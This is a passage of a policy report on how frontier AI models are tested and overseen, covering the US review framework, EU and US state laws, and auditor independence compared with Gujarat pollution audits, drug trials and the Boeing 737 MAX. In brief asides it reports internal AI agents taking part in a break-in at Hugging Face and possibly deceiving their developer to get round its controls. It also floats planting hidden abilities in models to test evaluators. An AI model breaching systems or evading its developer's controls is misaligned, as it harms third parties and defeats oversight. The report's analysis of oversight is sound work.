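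The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because testing before release matters more for open models. OpenAI can add safeguards to a closed model or withdraw it after a bad test result, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The exemption does less harm as long as open models are worse at hacking than the best closed ones.

Outsiders know these details only from unnamed sources, because the government has kept the framework private. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calling that decision "baffling". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that much of the industry did not know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners either. A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under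 the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But officials declined to hand over key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

There is a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train on published tasks and attackers could learn from them. It is much harder to see why the public can't know which kinds of model the framework covers, how long reviews take or what a company has to do to become a trusted partner.

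### Has federal approval become a condition of release?

The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. But the government's behaviour that summer gave companies good reason to think they needed its consent.

In June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are separate from the voluntary framework, to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This effectively forced Anthropic to take both models off the market. Officials worked with Anthropic on their security before the models became available again.

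OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but later that month the administration asked it to start with a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that argues there is now a de facto licensing system, quotes a public post in which he called the limited launch "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI shared the names of the first users with the government. In a public statement quoted by The National (2026), the company called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards broader availability.

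GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. The day before, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". Ten days later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) cited a CNBC report that companies needed government approval for their lists of early users. The White House again called participation voluntary.

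The official's statement is correct about the law, but it doesn't describe the choice companies face. Anthropic had just lost two products from the market. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later. A company that declines a voluntary review and then has a serious incident would have a lot to explain to the officials who control its exports.

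By December this was a common interpretation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) also referred to a "de facto" licensing system.

That description seems right for closed models with the strongest hacking abilities. The evidence comes mainly from two cases, Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6, both from before the framework was finished. They are still strong cases, because one company lost its market and the other changed its launch plans and said why. The description doesn't fit elsewhere, since open models are exempt and some large developers may fall below the threshold. The government is not known to have permanently refused any model, and no company has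 openly defied it, so nobody knows what would happen if one did.

An informal licence has drawbacks that a legal one would not have. A company that wants to contest a decision has no published standard to cite and no obvious body to appeal to. The public can't tell whether officials delayed a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. And because the arrangement relies on requests, the next administration can end it without changing any law.

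The review of GPT-5.6 also missed the copies running inside OpenAI. The negotiations were about which customers could have the model, but in the week of its public launch, internal copies were taking part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What governments add

| | AISI | CAISSI | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, safeguards, effects on people | Security and capabilities | Hacking |
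| Access | By agreement with companies | By agreement with five companies | Voluntary on paper, hard to refuse for some |
| Power over a release | None of its own | None of its own | Considerable in practice |
| What the public sees | Selected results, some without models' names | No new reports, as of November 2026 | Neither the benchmark nor the framework |
| Money | Roughly $80 million a year | $10 million a year | Existing agency budgets |

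Government testers' clearest advantage is secret knowledge that company staff lack. AISI says that working out the paths to harm in detail often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. The National Cyber Security Centre brought a similar but smaller advantage to Zero Energy, because its specialists know how real organisations defend themselves.

Governments also earn nothing from a launch, so they have no commercial reason to hope for a low score. And they can give models from competing companies the same test. AISI ran The Last Ones on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it expects to test other labs' models on harder ranges too. A customer comparing the companies' own system cards would find different tests, scored in different ways.

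The American government can also make a company wait, which no research group can do. Developers often give no documented response to researchers' findings, but they are unlikely to ignore officials who can take their products off the market.

### What holds them back

Governments may have no product to sell, but they still have their own interests in AI. Part of the American order's stated purpose is "global AI dominance". Three days after signing it, President Trump issued a memorandum on making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The Congressional Research Service notes that agencies are to assess how models could serve offensive as well as defensive operations. The NSA is therefore judging the danger of tools that the US government may itself want to use. That could make it stricter about foreigners' access and more relaxed about risks at home.

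The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy research group, raises a related objection in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. OpenAI is in much the same position with its own framework, although it at least publishes its definition of Critical. The Federation suggests that research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should check the assessments, because their staff can work with secrets and don't depend on money from developers. A published set of criteria would also let companies see how to qualify as trusted partners. The Federation concedes that outside checks would take time and money, but they would allow some independent scrutiny without making the benchmark public.

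A more basic limit is that developers grant access voluntarily, so AISI can't test a model they withhold. Its access now also depends partly on the US government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted to see new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies". AISI still tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, so the request did not end AISI's access. It is not publicly known whether US officials had to finish their review first, and Conner lists sharing models with foreign governments among the questions the unpublished framework leaves open.

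If the US government did start to withhold models, Britain would lose early warning of dangers to its own networks, and the public everywhere would lose its best source of government test results. AISI publishes only some of its results, but it is currently the only one of these three bodies whose recent tests outsiders can read about.

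## What must developers now show to outsiders?

Government testers can examine only the models that developers agree to share. The European Union and three American states now have laws requiring developers to document how they analyse risk and show at least part of that work to someone else. Developers still do nearly all of the work themselves, from identifying harms to deciding whether to release a model. The laws differ mainly in who sees the work, how much they see, and whether anyone outside the company must check it.

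### Europe's act and code

The EU's AI Act has applied to companies that provide general-purpose models since August 2025. It imposes extra duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The company must notify the European Commission of such a model, test it, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce its risks.

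A separate Code of Practice explains how to do this, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, so it must still obey the Act but can choose another way to do it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, add that signing does not give a company a legal presumption of compliance. Only an official technical standard could provide that, and none exists yet for these models.

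The safety chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a signatory to look for possible dangers and always to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory sets its own capability thresholds, at least one of which must be higher than any level the model has reached. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors such as tests that fail to reveal a model's full ability.

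If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must not release, use or continue developing the model until it has fixed the problem. Anthropic therefore still has a commitment under the Code to hold back, similar to the one it removed from its own framework in February 2026. But the company decides what risk is acceptable, so it would break this commitment only if it went ahead after finding the risk unacceptable.

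The Code does influence how companies analyze risk. It describes at least 20 working days of testing as suitable for most risks and methods, whereas OpenAI completed its tests of GPT-4o in about a week in 2024.

The Commission's AI Office sees much more than the public does. It gets the company's full safety framework and, by the day of release, a report on the model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation no longer hold. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each test. If a model cheated in 2% of its runs, there would be about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that five samples included no cheating, although the office can ask for more.

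The company doesn't need the office's approval to release the model. It can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends a shorter one first and the office believes the company is acting in good faith. The public gets summaries of the framework and the report, without commercial secrets, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### When an outsider has to test the model

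The Code is stricter about outside testing than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own frameworks, which let the company decide whether to use it. Under the Code, with two exceptions, qualified independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's staff, and the company must give them enough access, information and time.

A company can skip the outside tests if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. To qualify, the new model must not create any materially different way for the harm to happen. It must score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would make the model materially more dangerous.

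This exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. A new flagship should rarely qualify, since companies release flagships because they are more capable. But the allowance for minor increases could cause trouble, because a model that skipped the outside tests can apparently serve as the comparison for the next one. If five successive models each scored 2% higher than the one before, the fifth would score about 10% above the original model, perhaps without any outsider having tested the five. The company is supposed to allow for measurement error at each step, but the Code sets no explicit limit on the total increase.

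The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 working days, and then treat the lack of outside tests as an additional uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception seems unavoidable while there are so few evaluators. But a company could exploit it by offering terms that good evaluators would refuse, so the AI Office would need to check the terms as well as the result of the search. A company that uses either exception has to justify it in its report to the office.

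After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not sue these evaluators or close their accounts for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. Signatories normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. This resembles the safe harbor that researchers asked for in 2024, but it protects only evaluators the company selects, using criteria it must publish.

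### What the AI Office can do about a bad report

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers. The AI Office can demand documents. If those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then order the company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

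In principle, these powers cover every stage of risk analysis. Officials can challenge a company's judgement as well as its paperwork if its threshold is too high or its safeguards are too weak. The European Commission says it would rather start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those are not enough.

It began using them quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over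 lab incidents* (2026) as reporting that these requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three intrusions, and that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents. OpenAI never meant to sell the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, in Europe or anywhere else. If the Act does not cover such models, the AI Office will be unable to use its powers, the strongest of any regulator, on some of the worst incidents so far.

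The office is also small. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, 38 of them in the AI safety team, and the Commission has proposed 38 more posts. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought the safety team alone needed 100 people.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, relies more on public disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they have most of the expertise, while government bodies gain the means to verify their claims.

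The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It focuses on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

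New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern as California's law, but it covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and its definition of a catastrophe starts at 100 people instead of 50. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The law firm Cooley points out that neither state requires an independent audit. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement, but it was removed after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). So in both states, the "trust" part of the arrangement is much further along than the "verify" part. Ziosi and her co-authors themselves write that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious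 incidents.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315, the first American law to require an independent audit of frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the law's scope as almost the same as California's. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers must register with the state's emergency management agency when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. They must publish a framework and hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. A company that later passes the revenue threshold has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

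The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to report an incident and breaking the developer's own framework. In the earlier worked example, releasing a model a few months sooner was worth $200 million. The penalties are small for these companies by comparison, so publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

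The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the final vote, sets out what each outsider may see. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions, but the developer may require the auditor to read documents on site and take no notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also get a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider to see the unredacted material.

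The developer must also send the emergency agency a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months. These summaries matter because most release tests miss internal use. But the public can't read them, because the act exempts them from freedom of information requests.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, internal use and the use of outside evaluators. The auditor checks whether the framework covers these subjects and whether the developer follows it. An important limit of the audit is that the auditor does not have to judge whether the approach is any good.

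A hypothetical developer has a model that can coach a beginner through making a dangerous virus. For biology, its framework requires a quiz of 100 multiple-choice questions before each release, and stronger safeguards if the model scores 95 or more. The model scores 91, so a senior manager signs the form and the company releases the model without further safeguards. The auditor checks the quiz, score and signature in the records and correctly reports that the company complied. But a multiple-choice quiz can't show whether the model gives useful help in a laboratory, and trained virologists might score only 60 on it.

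If a more careful developer promises a laboratory trial and tests by four outside teams but manages to bring in only three, its auditor may have to report a deviation, and the company could face a penalty. So a developer can make its audits easier by promising less. Karnofsky saw strict promises backfire in a similar way at Anthropic.

Vague promises are even safer for developers. The NYU centre quotes one company's framework as saying "we may also solicit external expert input". An auditor can't show that the company broke this promise, even if it never consults an outside expert.

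The audit would still catch some failures. OpenAI, for example, reportedly skipped tests on specially trained versions of its newer models. If a framework promised such tests, an auditor with access to the records should notice that they were missing. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. A developer that weakens its framework, for example by lowering a threshold, must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

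### The White House accord

The federal government has gone about this by agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety that, like the testing under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. It contained four commitments but no dates. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reported that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

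- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

The accord could put auditors into six companies a year before Illinois requires any. It also includes Meta, which stayed out of the European Code. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. The auditors are also due to start up to a month before the companies must have any standards to audit, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The published commitments do not require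 the companies to show the auditors' findings to the public or even the government.

### The rules compared

Under all five sets of rules, the developer names the harms, sets the thresholds and makes the first decision about whether to release a model. The rules differ in their checks on that work.

| | EU Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
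|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations); the Code binds only signatories | Developers with models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | As in California, if computing cost more than $100 million | As in California | Six companies |
| Must outsiders test the model? | Yes under the Code, with two exceptions | No | No | No | Not stated |
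| Must outsiders audit compliance? | No yearly audit, but the AI Office can investigate | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Can an outsider reject the developer's standard as too weak? | Yes, the AI Office | No such power for an auditor | No such power for an auditor | No such power for the auditor | Not stated |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger | None published |
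| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary | Framework and model reports | Framework and model reports | The same, plus a redacted audit report | A roadmap for safety controls |
| Enforcement | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |

The Illinois deadline for reporting incidents covers much less than the European ones, though it looks stricter. Most of the events on its list involve death, injury or a catastrophe. As far as the public knows, the Hugging Face break-in caused none of these. It would have counted only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue for a long time over whether they had. Under the European Code, a company has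 five days to report a serious security breach once it knows its model was involved, whether or not anyone was hurt. If a five-day rule had applied to the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI would have missed the deadline by more than three weeks.

### What other countries ask for

Few governments elsewhere require as much. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India and Kenya. They found 136 provisions on testing AI or verifying claims about it in laws, bills, official guidance and strategies. Ninety of these, about two in three, list self-assessment as a method. Only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, and some provisions are in both groups because they offer a choice.

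Six of the 136 provisions are legally binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's. (The paper's abstract mentions only the EU.) Many provisions name a kind of test but don't define a failing result. Fewer than a quarter of the separate provisions on risk assessment require anyone to show the result to a named authority.

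These figures count provisions without measuring their effects. A sentence in a British strategy document counts the same as an article of the AI Act, and many of the provisions concern companies or public bodies that use AI, for whom checking their own work may be adequate. The survey also left out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. Still, it found very few binding rules on independent testing that a government could copy.

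### The developers' objections

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law, while the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The trade groups mainly argued that an audit is premature because there are no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU centre replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that demand will help create the profession. It adds that the audit is modest, since auditors check only whether a company did what it said it would do. This is a good answer, but it partly concedes the critics' point, because Illinois could avoid the problem of missing standards only by not requiring auditors to judge whether a framework is adequate.

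Cost is a weaker objection. An audit takes staff time, and Illinois also charges developers for running the scheme. But companies with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from the audit. The computing for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in cost about $400,000, less than 0.1% of that revenue, and a check of documents and controls should need far less computing. Legal risk may be a bigger concern than the expense, since Cooley warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in court. This partly benefits the public, but it may also tempt companies to record and promise as little as the law allows.

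The laws already reduce some of the duplicate work that developers could complain about. In Illinois, a system card counts as the required report if it contains the right information, and in Europe, a company can refer to documents that the AI Office already has. Illinois would also accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule included an equivalent audit. No such rule exists yet, although members of Congress have drafted one.

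The differences between state laws that critics complain about are mostly compatible, although Levi and colleagues call the result a "patchwork". A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the deadlines in California, New York and Illinois, and one that plans for catastrophes involving 50 people has also planned for those involving 100. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises how closely Illinois follows the other two states' definitions and structure, which suggests that a common model is emerging. Developers still have to file separate papers with separate officials, and the burden would grow if many more states adopted their own definitions.

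The complaint that Europe's rules cover too many models has better support, because the safety chapter's lead drafters made it themselves. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. But computing power is getting cheaper, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, many of them far behind the most advanced ones. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest it, or judge models by their capabilities instead of the computing that went into them.

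## Can a checker paid by the company be trusted?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, and six companies have agreed with the White House to hire one by the end of 2026. An auditor who displeases a client may lose the next contract, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Companies also normally hire their own auditors in accounting, food safety and environmental protection. In one case, economists changed this arrangement for some companies but not others and measured the difference.

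### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat is an industrial state in western India with three of the country's five most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney smoke. The firm then sent a report to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

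The safeguards were strong on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently selling reports without doing all the measurements.

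*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old system.

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
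| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges repeated auditors' readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit, and 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

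The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Firms that worked under both sets of rules at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new rules. This suggests that the drop didn't happen only because better auditors volunteered for the new scheme. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, and 39% of auditors' particulate readings were still in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

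About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

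The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Those penalties were a serious threat, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

The plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. If a central fund had paid the auditors but the plants had still chosen them, the plants could have kept looking for lenient ones. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, they couldn't have afforded to take the measurements. Without the repeat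 readings, auditors could have taken bribes on top of the higher fee.

In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither the plant nor the regulator chooses the auditor. According to J-PAL, the plants still pay the auditors, but at a fixed price. So an auditor may be paid by a company and still be fairly independent, as long as the company can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

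### Drug trials that manufacturers pay for

Many of the Gujarat auditors made up numbers, but a sponsor can also influence research in which all the numbers are real. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

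Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Only four papers compared findings on harmful effects, too few to show whether sponsorship affected those findings.

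The sponsored studies didn't seem less careful. Cochrane found no difference between them and other studies in how well they randomised patients or followed them up. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there was an industry bias that standard checks of a study's methods could not explain. A company can produce such a bias by choosing a convenient question, for instance by comparing its new drug with a low dose of a rival. Interpretation may matter too, because the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies.

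This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because nobody assigned the funding at random. Companies may mostly fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to believe in, and those trials would turn out well even without bias. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* later found a similar pattern, with 92% of trials funded only by industry favouring the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. Both figures are probably higher than for trials in general, since doctors are more likely to cite a success.

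An honest AI evaluator could mislead people in the same way. Suppose a developer hires a biosecurity group to find out whether a model helps novices grow one virus. The group may test this perfectly and truthfully report that the model doesn't help them, even though it is very good at helping experts alter a different virus. Checking the group's methods would not reveal the problem, because the developer caused it by choosing the question.

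### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new aircraft design, but for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' own staff do part of the work. Under a programme dating from 2005, some Boeing employees acted as the FAA's "authorized representatives" and checked whether Boeing's designs met the FAA's rules. They knew the aircraft better than most officials could, but they were checking their own employer's designs.

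The FAA meant to delegate the routine, low-risk work and keep the critical or novel parts for itself. For the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks in 2013. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that together killed 346 people.

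The committee's investigators found several cases in which authorised representatives knew about important safety issues but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. They had tried to raise such issues inside Boeing. A legal settlement that took effect in January 2016 had already barred the two most senior people in Boeing's programme from acting as advocates for the company. Ten months later, 39% of the representatives who answered an internal Boeing survey said they had experienced "undue pressure".

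Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so it might be partisan. But the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General also found that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Yet the inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, so an auditor who checked only for that would have given them a good report.

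Delegation by itself doesn't explain the crashes. The FAA was already delegating heavily between 2010 and 2018, when American airlines had only one passenger death. The committee also says that senior FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own experts in ways that suited Boeing, so employing the checkers directly would not have removed the pressure. The FAA's more specific failure was to rely on Boeing's analysis of MCAS, a new and critical system, without understanding it well enough to notice what was wrong.

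### What carries over to AI

Developers have more control over their evaluators than a plant in Gujarat had over its auditor, because the plant had to get an audit, whereas most developers can still choose not to invite outsiders at all. Access matters as much as money in AI, since even an evaluator that accepts no payment needs the company's permission to test its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence may discourage evaluators from publishing unwelcome findings, and METR has admitted to feeling some of this pressure. Such pressure is a much milder problem than inventing measurements, and there is no sign that the main AI evaluators have done anything like that.

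The method that kept the Gujarat auditors honest is harder to copy. Two technicians who measure smoke from the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, and the law sets a limit on those readings. The researchers could therefore treat the second reading as the truth and pay auditors according to how close their own readings came to it.

If two evaluators disagree about whether a model can break into a hardened network, there may be no correct answer to check their results against, since one may have used better software or more computing power. A bonus for finding dangerous abilities would reward exaggeration. Each developer also sets its own thresholds, so there is no agreed limit.

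Duflo and colleagues mention another way to check a checker, from a theoretical paper by the economist David Rahman. The employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. In AI, an oversight body could train a model to hide a dangerous ability and give it to several evaluators. Those who missed the ability, or found it and didn't report it, would do badly on the test. The test wouldn't require agreement on how much danger is acceptable. However, an evaluator who is good at finding planted faults might still miss those that weren't planted.

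Random assignment would need changes too. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms with broadly similar skills in its first year. Frontier AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise, so a lottery might send experts in AI deception to test a model's knowledge of viruses. An outside body could instead choose from the qualified candidates for each job. Auditors would still gain nothing from being known as lenient, which is the main benefit of the Gujarat system.

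Honest reports also reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the plants. The Belfer Center's study suggests that AI companies often give no public response to what outsiders find. Making evaluators more independent would improve their findings, but a developer free to ignore the findings might behave much as before.

### Who should pay?

AI evaluators currently rely on charitable grants and payments from developers. The usual safeguard is that payment doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues support that rule but consider it insufficient, because an evaluator may still expect a favourable report to lead to more work.

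Financial auditors also try to avoid depending on any one client. Their rules often treat a client as a possible threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. These limits are hard to apply to frontier AI. A firm that audited only frontier developers, each paying the same fee, would need at least seven clients to get below 15% and eleven to get below 10%, and there may not be eleven frontier developers that want an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also work for other kinds of company, or that AI might need a higher limit.

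They list several other sources of money:

- insurers that cover a developer's losses;
- a fund that a regulator runs;
- businesses that use the models in high-stakes work; and
- a levy on the whole industry, which an industry body or an independent organisation would collect.

They don't choose between these, because there is little evidence about how well each would work, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Insurers are attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, some refuse to cover harm from AI at all, and those that do cover it have little reason to pay for research into the very worst cases. A policy that pays out at most $1 billion costs the insurer the same whether the damage is $1 billion or $50 billion.

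Paying auditors from a levy or a regulator's fund would come closest to what worked in Gujarat. Ten audits a year at $1 million each would cost $10 million, which is very little for the largest developers. Whoever runs the fund would also have to choose the auditors, or at least stop developers from choosing them, because developers could otherwise still favour lenient ones.

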